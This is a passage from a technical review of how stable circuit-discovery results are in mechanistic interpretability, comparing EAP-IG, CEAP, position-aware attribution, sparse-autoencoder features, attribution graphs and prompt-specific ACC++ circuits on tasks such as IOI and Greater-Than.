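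The search procedure can then turn one change in rank into several changes in the selected edges. Méloux and colleagues start with the 30 edges that have the largest absolute scores and add more, up to 2,000, until the selection contains a path from the model's input to its output. The procedure, which they take from Hanna and colleagues, also prunes edges that have no path to the output. Suppose the edges u → v and v → w both rank near the top, but connect to the output only through an edge from w that ranks 30th. If that edge falls to 31st and the top 30 still contain another complete path, the search stops before adding it and prunes the other two.

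This pruning leaves very small circuits. On the original IOI dataset, EAP-IG with its standard settings gives a 7-edge circuit for Llama Instruct that disagrees with the full model on 69% of prompts. The search stops when it finds a connected path, whether or not the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Some of the instability may therefore be in which few edges the search picks from a much larger mechanism. Extracting circuits large enough to reach a set level of faithfulness would test this.

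Research on image models also suggests that borderline components cause much of the instability. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeats circuit discovery on vision transformers and classifies edges as stable if they appear in more than 90% of runs, borderline if they appear in 50–90%, and unstable below that. The circuits become steadily more stable as the number of images increases, as we would expect if sampling error caused much of the variation.

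*Certified Circuits* (2026) leaves borderline components undecided. The method repeats discovery with 1,000 random deletions from the dataset and includes a component only if the probability of selecting it is above a threshold. In 40 runs with different random seeds on each of 100 image classes, the circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973. The seeds only change which images the method deletes from the same dataset, so this doesn't show how stable the circuits would be with new images.

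### Why does the bootstrap disturb circuits more than paraphrasing?

Paraphrasing can change a prompt's wording while keeping its names or numbers. If an edge's effect depends mainly on those names, comparing paraphrases misses most of the variation. A bootstrap resample changes how much each prompt counts. For example, a prompt on which an edge has an unusually large effect may appear three times in one resample and be missing from the next.

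This doesn't explain why bootstrapping also lowers overlap more than using new datasets does. The average effects in two bootstrap resamples of n prompts should differ by about as much as those in two new datasets of n prompts, because the variance of the difference is about 2σ²/n in both cases, where σ is the standard deviation of the effects. If the datasets were similar in size and composition, the overlaps should have been similar too, but without SVA they were 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.75 for new datasets.

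The error rates suggest that the bootstrap and the new datasets used different sources of prompts. On IOI, Llama Instruct's circuits had an error of 0.69 on both the original dataset and the bootstrap resamples, but only 0.22 on the new datasets and 0.18 on the paraphrases. Reweighting the same prompts is unlikely to cause a difference that large. Méloux and colleagues used both a ready-made IOI dataset from Hanna and colleagues and the prompt generator of Wang and colleagues. Most likely, the bootstrap resampled the ready-made prompts, while the new datasets came from the generator. The published means of 0.561 and 0.790 would then partly compare two sources of prompts rather than two kinds of resampling.

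That probably isn't the whole explanation. On Greater-Than, the error rates were similar under the bootstrap and on new datasets (0.21 and 0.24 for Llama), but the overlaps were 0.42 and 0.74. If the generated datasets were larger, their averages would be more precise and their circuits more stable. Comparing bootstrap resamples with new datasets of the same size from the same generator would settle this. Until then, the low bootstrap figures are good evidence that these circuits are fragile, but weak evidence that reusing old prompts is inherently worse than writing new ones.

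The overlaps for GPT-2 small also form several clusters instead of one continuous range. Méloux and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the search can find several distinct circuits for the same task, each of them stable. A mean overlap of 0.67 could therefore be an average of some pairs that are nearly identical and others that have little in common.

### Changing the method instead of the prompts

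Méloux and colleagues also kept the dataset fixed and extracted a circuit with each of seven settings. They varied the estimator, using plain EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a shortcut that uses only the clean and counterfactual runs. They also tried taking the median of an edge's scores instead of their sum, and replacing activations with averages instead of counterfactual values. They then compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven.

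In Llama Instruct, the overlap with the median circuit was as low as 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on Greater-Than. The circuit sizes imply that the IOI circuits, with 9 and 6 edges, shared one edge, and the Greater-Than circuits, with 10 and 28 edges, shared 3. Replacing the sum with the median and changing nothing else gave IOI circuits of 7 and 6 edges that shared only 2.

A low overlap can result from a difference in circuit size rather than disagreement. The lowest overlap for the base Llama model, 0.016, is between a circuit of 448 edges and one of 7. This is the highest overlap possible for circuits of those sizes (7/448), so the small circuit must lie entirely inside the large one. Studies should report circuit sizes as well as overlap, because the overlap alone could make this look like total disagreement.

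Méloux and colleagues warn that two teams could easily analyse the same model on the same task and disagree entirely about how it works. The Llama Instruct results support that. In GPT-2 small, however, three of the seven settings gave the same 20-edge IOI circuit, including the one that used medians instead of sums. One version of EAP-IG gave a 5-edge circuit whose overlap with the 20-edge circuit was only 0.042. The estimator therefore mattered much more here than the aggregation method.

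These differences can't come from sampling, because the prompts were the same. If the researcher changes only the estimator, the quantity being estimated stays the same, so the disagreement between the results is approximation error. Changing the intervention changes the quantity itself, so two different circuits may both be right. Replacing the sum with a median also changes the quantity. For example, the earlier head with effects of 0.9 and 0 had a mean of 0.3 but a median of 0.

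Different circuits can also perform about equally well. On Greater-Than, six of the seven settings produced circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20 for Llama Instruct, even though the circuits overlapped little. On IOI, six settings gave similarly high errors, between 0.69 and 0.72.

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues replaced the counterfactual prompt with noise in the token embeddings, the vectors representing the input tokens. They tried nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 on IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. More noise generally raised the circuit error and lowered the overlap, but above 0.5 the circuits became more stable while performing poorly. Relative variation in overlap and error peaked at about 0.2, where the average error was still fairly low. Méloux and colleagues recommend 0.2 as a starting point for stress tests on this model. Such a test can help find fragile edges,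 but it doesn't measure the sampling error of a circuit found with ordinary counterfactual prompts, because the amplitude is part of the intervention.

### A better approximation

If approximation error makes circuits less stable, a more accurate estimator should help. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Like EAP-IG, it moves the input in K equal steps along a straight line from the counterfactual x⁰ to the clean prompt xᴷ, and calculates a gradient at each step. Let a be one number in the activation, aᵏ its value at step k, and M the output measure. EAP-IG gives it the score

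(aᴷ − a⁰) · (1/K) · Σ ∂M(xᵏ)/∂a,

and CEAP gives it the score

Σ (aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ) · ∂M(xᵏ)/∂a,

where both sums run from k = 0 to K − 1. An edge's score is the total over all the numbers in its activation. EAP-IG multiplies the whole change in the activation by the average gradient, so each gradient has the same weight. CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. If the activation moves by the same amount in every step, the two formulas give the same result. In a nonlinear network it usually doesn't.

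Wu and colleagues give an example in which the output is the sum of two branches, and the input moves from 0 to 3. In three equal steps, it looks like this:

| Step | Change in branch 1 | Gradient for branch 1 | Change in branch 2 | Gradient for branch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Branch 1 changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, and branch 2 changes it by 1, so patching branch 2 has the larger effect. CEAP gives exactly these scores. EAP-IG gives branch 1 a score of 5/3 × 2/3 = 1.11 and branch 2 a score of 3 × 1/3 = 1, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Branch 1 does most of its moving in the step where it has no influence on the output, and EAP-IG ignores this. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, but their order is the same.)

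Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, and that EAP-IG can fail to do so. The residual stream is also a sum, but later layers transform it nonlinearly, so the proof doesn't cover a whole transformer. A more accurate ranking also isn't necessarily more stable. If EAP-IG made the same mistake in every sample, its circuits would overlap perfectly despite being wrong.

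They therefore tested stability directly on IOI, Greater-Than and SVA, using two sizes of model from each of two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. From about 10,000 prompts per task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 without replacement, found a circuit for each, and calculated the overlap between each of the six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each template, since different templates can activate different circuits, and for a range of circuit sizes. Both methods used 200 steps, compared with the five that Hanna and colleagues used for EAP-IG, so coarse steps are unlikely to explain much of any difference between the two methods.

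CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as or more than EAP-IG's, but they were not consistently more faithful. On SVA in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, CEAP reached good faithfulness with fewer edges for nearly all templates, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that both methods score edges while the whole network moves from the counterfactual to the clean prompt. In a faithfulness test, the edges outside the circuit stay at their counterfactual values, so the activations follow a different path from the one used for scoring.

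Changing the weights in the formula reduced the instability under EAP-IG with no change to the model or the task, so at least some of that instability comes from the approximation. CEAP is also an approximation in a real transformer, so it doesn't show how much instability would remain with exact effects.

### The model's share and the method's share

For a given choice of counterfactuals and output measure, differences between the exact effects on individual prompts are properties of the model and would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. When attribution scores vary more, relative to their mean, than the exact effects, the excess variation comes from the attribution method. Changes from one resample to the next come from sampling error, cut-offs and pruning. These changes depend partly on the model, because more varied effects require more prompts to estimate precisely,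 but the researcher chooses the number of prompts and the selection rule.

The published overlaps don't separate these contributions, so an overlap of 0.67 for GPT-2 small on IOI doesn't mean that a third of the mechanism changes between prompts. To measure the part due to approximation, a researcher could calculate exact effects for the same prompts, resample the prompts, and apply the same selection rule. If the overlap stayed near 0.67, sampling and selection would be responsible for the instability. If it rose to 0.9, most of the instability would come from approximation error in the attribution scores.

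Measuring the exact effect of every edge takes a lot of compute, but a researcher could measure only the edges near the cut-off. With 1,000 prompts, 200 borderline edges need 400,000 runs, compared with about 65 million for all the edges. This would miss important edges that the attribution method scored near zero, so it would also make sense to check a random sample of the low-ranked edges.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers routinely report the mean overlap and the variation in circuit error under bootstrap resampling, and suggest describing a distribution over possible circuits instead of seeking a single true one. That distribution would describe uncertainty about which edges have the largest average effects, but not which edges the model uses on which prompts. For example, an edge could appear in every resampled circuit even if it had an effect of 1.25 on 80% of prompts and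 none on the rest.

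## Does stability depend on the size of the unit examined?

Resampling a dataset tests how precisely it determines the averages. To find out whether a model uses the same parts on every prompt, researchers have to extract a circuit for each prompt and see which parts recur. Li and Subramani did this with 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, in five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic ("true and (false or true)"), IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

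They ran the analysis at two scales. The large-scale units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, with 234 to 1,188 per model. The small-scale units were single MLP neurons, with 229,376 to 350,208 per model. Unless stated otherwise, a prompt circuit below is the top-scoring 10% of units on one prompt.

### Counting what recurs

For a threshold P, the task circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least a share P of the n prompt circuits. Reuse is the share of a prompt circuit Cᵢ that belongs to S, averaged over prompts:

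Reuse@P = (1/n) Σ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

Suppose four prompts have the circuits ABCD, ABCE, ABFG and AHIJ. If a unit must appear in at least half the circuits to be in S, then S is {A, B, C}. It contains 3/4, 3/4, 2/4 and 1/4 of the units in the four circuits, respectively, so Reuse is 9/16, or 56%. If a unit must appear in every circuit, S is {A} and Reuse falls to 25%.

The table gives results at a threshold of half the prompts. The second scoring method, relevance patching (RelP), multiplies the usual difference in activations by a modified gradient, computed with attention patterns and normalisation factors held constant.

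| Measure | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap, in points of accuracy | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Stricter thresholds lower both figures. With EAP-IG, mean Reuse for heads and blocks was 60.8% when units had to appear in at least 85% of the prompt circuits, and 38.5% when they had to appear in all of them. For neurons, it was already effectively zero at the 85% threshold.

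Blocks can have high Reuse even when their neurons have low Reuse. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons. If a different 900 of them mattered on each prompt, the block would matter every time, but hardly any neuron would. Finding the same block in every prompt circuit therefore doesn't show that the block does the same thing on every prompt.

### What would chance produce?

If each prompt circuit were a random 10% of the units, each unit would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits, with a standard deviation of 9.5. No unit would appear in close to 500, so Reuse would be zero at both scales. Even 3.9% is therefore more than chance would produce. In a model with 240,000 neurons, where a typical prompt circuit contains 24,000, 3.9% of the circuit is more than 900 neurons.

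But scores aren't random in this way, because a block is much bigger than a head and tends to score higher. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 blocks, and a prompt circuit contains 24 units. On addition, EAP-IG chose 23.7 blocks and 0.3 heads on average. A scoring method that always ranked blocks above heads but otherwise chose at random would include each block in 24/26, or 92%, of the prompt circuits, so all 26 would enter the task circuit and Reuse would be 100%. The real figures for this model were 91–100%, so they are hardly evidence of a stable mechanism.

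The evidence from Llama 3.2 3B is better. Its prompt circuits have 70 units, and on addition these nearly always include all 28 blocks. If the other 42 were random heads, Reuse would be 28/70, or 40%, and no head would enter the task circuit. The task circuit actually has about 29 heads as well as the 28 blocks. A fair test would measure the stability of heads and blocks separately.

A model can also reuse the same parts across inputs without being able to do the task. Li and Subramani tracked heads and blocks through the training of OLMo-2-1B, a model with public checkpoints. At a threshold of 95%, Reuse was highest during the first 32 billion training tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task. The model was then still near chance on addition, ARC and the colour questions. Reuse fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and stayed between 0 and 26% for the rest of the main training phase.

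### Stable parts that every task needs

A part that recurs on every addition prompt may recur on every other kind of prompt too. To check, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit by setting its outputs to zero, then measured accuracy on all six tasks, using 200 new prompts per task. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit, minus its average loss from ablating each of the other five. If addition loses 70 points from ablating its own circuit and an average of 69 from ablating the others, the gap is 1 point.

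For heads and blocks chosen by EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage on average than ablating another task's circuit. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. With mean ablation, the difference was 1.6 points for heads and blocks and 36.1 points for neurons.

The overlaps between circuits explain the difference. For large units, the EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, and in the Gemma 2 models, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical. For small units, only the two ARC tasks shared many neurons. Some of the overlap between large units is unavoidable, since two circuits that each contain 24 of the same 26 blocks must have an overlap of at least 22/26, or 0.85.

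Li and Subramani's large-unit circuits overlap even for tasks as different as addition and science questions, which weakens the common argument that shared components mean a shared algorithm. Merullo and colleagues, for example, found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. They took this as evidence that the two tasks have steps in common, which may still be true.

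The shared parts may still do something we can describe. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 units (14 blocks and three heads) belong to all six task circuits. One head sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends to whatever the task is about, giving 34% of its attention to the digits in the addition task and 47% to the names in IOI. "This head attends to task-relevant tokens" could be a good general claim about the model, but it explains little about how the model adds.

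Unlike the other tasks, addition has some large units that are specific to it. Li and Subramani isolated the units that appear in every addition circuit but not in another task's circuit. Ablating these units removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

The necessity scores in the table are harder to interpret. Each score is the model's accuracy with a random control set outside the task circuit ablated, minus its accuracy with the circuit ablated, divided by the full model's accuracy. If the model scores 80% intact, 60% without the control set and 20% without the circuit, necessity is (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5. The control set is meant to contain the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. That is impossible for addition in Gemma 2 2B, where the circuit has 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, and in Llama 3.2 3B, where it has all 28. A high score may therefore reflect only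 how much any model depends on its MLP blocks. Neuron circuits don't have this problem, because enough neurons remain outside the circuit to form a control set of the same size.

### Two scoring methods, two sets of stable parts

EAP-IG and RelP both show the contrast between large and small units, but they often identify different units as important. On the same prompt, the two methods' scores for heads and blocks had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 at the large scale and 0.16 at the small scale. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks were more alike than the circuits the two methods found for the same task.

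Some of the disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things. Li and Subramani calculated RelP's gradient on the counterfactual prompt, which corresponds to restoring a clean activation, while EAP-IG averages gradients along the path between the two prompts. A head can rank first by restoration and twelfth by removal, as L9H9 did. Whatever the cause, a unit can recur on nearly every prompt under one method and not under the other, so high Reuse doesn't validate the scores. A method consistently biased towards certain units will also find them every time.

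### The same head at different positions

A head or neuron is also a large unit in that it runs at every token position. In the IOI circuit, the Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John" and the Name Mover Heads act at the end of the sentence. But most automated methods add up each edge's scores over all positions before ranking the edges.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) describe two ways in which adding up an edge's scores across positions distorts the ranking. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, its total is zero and it drops out, although it was important at both. An edge that scores 2 at one position and 0 elsewhere has a total of 2, so it ranks below an edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions, which has a total of 3.

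A test on IOI in GPT-2 small compared two rankings of edges, one that lets scores with opposite signs cancel across positions and one that doesn't. Of the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the rankings. Only 3.9% differed when the same ranking method was used on different subsets of the data. Measured as intersection over union, the overlaps are about 0.71 and 0.93. Adding up scores across positions therefore changed the circuit much more than changing the prompts did.

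Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) gives every head and block a separate node at each position. It also scores connections between positions, which ordinary edge attribution leaves out. A head combines a query from the current position with keys and values from this and earlier positions. PEAP replaces one of these vectors with its counterfactual version, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change in output by the gradient. The result is a score for that vector, such as the value that a Name Mover Head reads from "Mary".

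Averaging these scores over prompts requires token positions that have the same role in each prompt. "The war lasted" and "The Black Plague lasted" have subjects of different lengths, so the fourth token has a different role in each. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans such as "subject" and "start year". They add the scores within each span and then average over prompts. People can write the schema, or a language model can, using information about which tokens influence the prediction.

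They tested the method on IOI, Greater-Than and a task about gender bias in pronouns, using 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to evaluate it. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this difference comes from how edges are counted, because an ordinary circuit must include each edge at every position.

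The choice of spans also affects the result. On Greater-Than, the human schema separated the first two digits of the start year from the last two, while a schema written by a language model without the token information put all four in one span. Small circuits found with the second schema were less faithful. All prompts must also have the same spans in the same order, so ABBA and BABA prompts are hard to pool if each name has its own span. These experiments show that position matters in averages over prompts, but they don't show whether a head at one position recurs more or less reliably than the head as a whole.

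### Would learned features be better units?

Neurons are awkward units to study because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network to express the model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. One such network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), reconstructs the activations at one point in the model. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.

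Li and Subramani repeated their analysis with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Mean Reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model. Most of the increase came from addition, where Reuse rose from 4% to 41%. On Boolean logic and ARC, Reuse stayed at 2–5%. Features were about as task-specific as neurons, but task circuits contained only about a tenth as many features as neurons.

On IOI, ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features reduced the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. That is plausible, since the names vary too, but the second test also removed far more features,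 because a prompt's top 10% contains roughly 1,000 to 3,000. Ablating 256 of the features specific to each prompt would be a fairer comparison.

Features also come in different sizes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes with "during". A single feature for producing that word should have been active on all twelve prompts, but no feature was. They report that features seem to become less general as the number of features increases. Li and Subramani found this only for addition, where Reuse fell slightly when they used SAEs four times as large. It stayed the same for IOI and the colour questions.

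### How an attribution graph describes one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use features to trace how a model produces a particular word. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which has sparse features like an SAE but learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same next word as the original model on half of a varied set of test prompts.

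Since half isn't enough, the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They take the attention patterns and normalisation factors from a run of the original model, hold them fixed, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the real blocks. The local model then reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt. The attention patterns and error terms would be different on another prompt.

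An attribution graph is a map of this local model. Its nodes are the active features at each position, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible next words. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t),

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the direct connections between the two features. If s has an activation of 3 and the connection has a strength of 0.5, s contributes 1.5 to the input of t. With the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed, the incoming edges of t add up exactly to its input before the activation function.

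A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The researchers estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths, then keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. They then manually group features with related roles.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applies the method to an unfinished sentence that calls for the capital of the state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". A more direct path also runs from Dallas to "Austin", so the model appears to reason in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time.

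The graphs don't explain why a head attends where it does, because they treat attention patterns as fixed. For some prompts, this is the main thing to explain. In the IOI circuit, for example, the central step is that the S-Inhibition Heads change where the Name Mover Heads attend.

### From one graph to other prompts

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" and say they can't guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published examples as a biased sample. They report that the model sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts the line, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other half, or the model doesn't always plan.

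They tested each graph by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker but the "say a capital" features barely changed, as the graph predicted. They then graphed the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and substituted its California features for the Texas features in the Dallas run, and the model answered "Sacramento".

That experiment supports a claim beyond one prompt, because features found on the Oakland prompt worked as expected on the Dallas prompt. The result also makes it unlikely that the model had memorised "Dallas, so Austin". But the two prompts differ only in the city, and the swap doesn't show how often the model takes the two-step route on other questions. Repeated interventions on the Dallas prompt can confirm the mechanism there, but they don't add prompts to the sample.

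A more ambitious approach is to look for connections that are the same on every prompt. *Circuit Insights* (2025) writes the direct contribution of one transcoder feature to a later one as a product of two factors. The first is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the input. The second is the dot product of the vector the earlier feature writes and the vector the later feature reads. This dot product is fixed once the transcoder is trained. Ameisen and colleagues call the fixed factor a virtual weight, V. For a cross-layer transcoder, they first sum the vectors the earlier feature writes at all the layers in between.

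The trouble is that two features can have a large virtual weight but never be active together, in which case the connection has no effect on real text. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, this interference is common. To reduce it, the researchers adjust each weight for how often the two features are active together:

adjusted weight = V · E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ],

where the expectations are averages over a large set of text. Suppose V is 2, the source feature s has an activation of 3 whenever it is active, and the target feature t always has the same activation when it is active. If s is active every time t is, the adjusted weight is 6. If s is active half of those times, it is 3, and if they are never active together, it is 0.

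The adjustment makes the connections easier to interpret but dependent on the choice of text. The adjusted weight between two arithmetic features could be high in a set of sums and close to zero in a set of novels, just as head K's average effect depended on the share of ABBA prompts. The adjusted weight also misses cases where one feature always keeps another switched off, because the two are never active together. Neither version of the weight includes influence that passes through attention heads.

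Addition is the most successful case, because the researchers could run Claude 3.5 Haiku on the whole population, all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept the features that were active on at least ten sums, and most of the connections among these features made sense. For instance, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted features for answers ending in 5. A graph for the single sum 36 + 59 had already suggested this connection, and the fixed weights showed that it was part of a wider pattern.

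Running every sum also exposed mistakes. The researchers had looked only at example texts and had taken a feature for "6 plus 9" to be a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common when nobody can list all the inputs, as with features for refusing a request.

### Stable across settings, or across prompts?

Attribution graphs have their own stability problem, because which edges remain depends on how much the researcher prunes. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) prunes the same graph with several combinations of node and edge thresholds, and gives each edge a stability score equal to the share of pruned graphs that contain it. Edges in every pruned graph form the core, other edges in at least half of the graphs are "contingent", and the rest count as noise.

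The node and edge thresholds have to vary in opposite directions, so that some settings keep few nodes but many edges and others do the reverse. If one setting always removed more than another, the core would be the smallest pruned graph.

Parekh tested nine pruning settings on 50 short factual prompts in Gemma 2 2B and 20 in Llama 3.2 1B. Two prunings of the same graph overlapped by an average of 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. Two researchers who used different settings for the Dallas and Oakland graphs could therefore find an overlap of about a third even if the unpruned graphs were identical.

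The cores were about 40 times smaller than all the pruned graphs combined, and retained 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. The Gemma figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the core beat the same number of randomly chosen edges on only 37 of the 50 prompts. The patching results are stronger. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the core nodes with those from a prompt with a different answer. This moved the logits towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence scores.

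An edge with a stability score of 1 survives every pruning setting tested on this prompt, but it may not appear on any other prompt. One edge could score 1 on the Dallas prompt and be missing from the Oakland graph, while another could score 0.6 on all 50 prompts. The first would be a secure finding about one input, and the second may be a weaker but more general part of the mechanism. A study of generality would need to measure both each edge's stability score and how many prompts it appears on.

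### Combining graphs from many prompts

*Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for locating the features involved in a particular fact, combines graphs for different phrasings of that fact. The same word can be at a different position in each phrasing, so the method adds up each feature's scores over positions and divides by the prompt's median score. It then pools the results Φ(p) over m prompts with a power mean:

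pooled score = ((1/m) Σ Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The exponent ρ determines whether the score favors recurrence or strength. If one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest, both have an ordinary mean of 1. The recurring feature also scores 1 with ρ = ½ and ρ = 2, but the other scores 0.25 with ρ = ½ and 2 with ρ = 2. *Circuit-Diff* reports both versions, as "breadth" and "peak", to distinguish between features that have the same mean.

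Before pooling, however, it discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings. This removes noise, but also removes any feature whose role really reverses with the wording.

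## Do different wordings of a task use different parts of the model?

Pooling graphs from several phrasings makes most sense if the model handles the phrasings similarly. A researcher can check this by tracing a separate circuit on each prompt and seeing whether the circuits group by wording. Gabriel Franco and colleagues at Boston University did this for IOI in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a tracing method called ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication).

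### Tracing a circuit from one run

ACC++ explains why each attention head attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. At each position, a head gives every available token a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The score that links position d to position s is

score(d, s) = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s),

where x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. The directions uₖ and vₖ and the strengths σₖ come from a standard decomposition of the head's weights, so they are the same for every prompt. Each k is a separate channel, and every head in GPT-2 small has 64 of them. A channel adds a lot to the score if x_d points strongly along uₖ and x_s along vₖ.

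Since x_d is a running sum of the outputs of earlier components, the score also splits exactly into one contribution for each combination of component and channel. These combinations are the candidate signals, and the same split works for x_s. The tracing then has five steps:

1. Start with the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer.
2. For each head among them, take a pair of tokens that the head links strongly, such as the final "to" and "Mary".
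3. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each candidate signal contributes to that attention weight. A signal that raises every token's score equally contributes nothing, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores.
4. Remove the highest-ranked signals one at a time, recalculating the weight after each removal, until it falls below 2.5/n, where n is the number of tokens the head can attend to. The removed signals become edges of the circuit.
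5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the heads that sent those signals, and continue until there is no attention left to explain.

The Mary and John prompt has 14 tokens, so the threshold at the final "to" is 2.5/14, or about 0.18. Suppose a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.60 (the weights here are invented). Removing the top signal lowers the weight to 0.36, and removing the next lowers it to 0.14, which is below the threshold. The circuit therefore gets two edges and leaves out all the weaker signals.

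This arithmetic uses only the model's weights and the activations from one ordinary run, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of counterfactual prompt. But the method tests only whether a signal is needed for a head's attention, not for the answer. In a separate check, Franco and colleagues found that ablating the traced signals often changed performance on IOI, while ablating random signals had much weaker effects. The trace also stops at MLP blocks, so if a block sends a signal, the circuit includes the block but not whatever caused it to send the signal.

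### Circuits that group by name order or by wording

The balanced set of 3,000 IOI prompts has 15 wordings, each in both name orders. Some wordings describe quite different scenes, such as an argument or a trip to a shop. Others are nearly the same. For example, one ends in "decided to give it to", and another repeats the object's name instead of "it". Franco and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M (similar in size) and Gemma 2 2B, and traced a circuit for every prompt that each model answered correctly.

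They described each circuit as a set of edges, each labelled with the channel it uses, and defined the distance between two circuits as 1 minus their overlap. They then grouped the circuits with average-linkage clustering, which starts with each circuit in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at a chosen height gives the families.

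The tree is evidence of families only if its branches match labels the clustering did not use, because clustering produces a tree from any data, even random data. In GPT-2 small, the two main branches separate ABBA prompts from BABA prompts, and neither clearly divides further by wording. Pythia-160M's tree has a larger number of small clusters, which match the wording. Gemma 2 2B's tree doesn't clearly match either label.

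The circuits within each family are less alike than these trees suggest. For each model, the table gives the average distance between circuits that share a name order or a wording, divided by the average distance between all the model's circuits. This ratio would be 1 if sharing a name order or wording made no difference.

| Circuits compared | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
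| Both ABBA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Both BABA | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Same wording, mean of 15 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Same wording, range | 0.85–0.99 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.94–0.99 |

About half of all pairs share a name order, so the figures for GPT-2 small imply that circuits from opposite orders are only about 6% further apart than those from the same order. If the average distance were 0.8, for example, the overlap would be about 0.22 within an order and 0.18 between orders. On this measure, wording matters at least as much as name order, even in GPT-2 small.

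ABBA and BABA circuits can split cleanly even if the average difference between them is small. A few signals could appear in almost every ABBA circuit and almost no BABA circuit, while most of the other labelled edges (about 220 per circuit in total) vary from prompt to prompt for unrelated reasons. Name order would then be a real effect modifier but account for little of the total variation.

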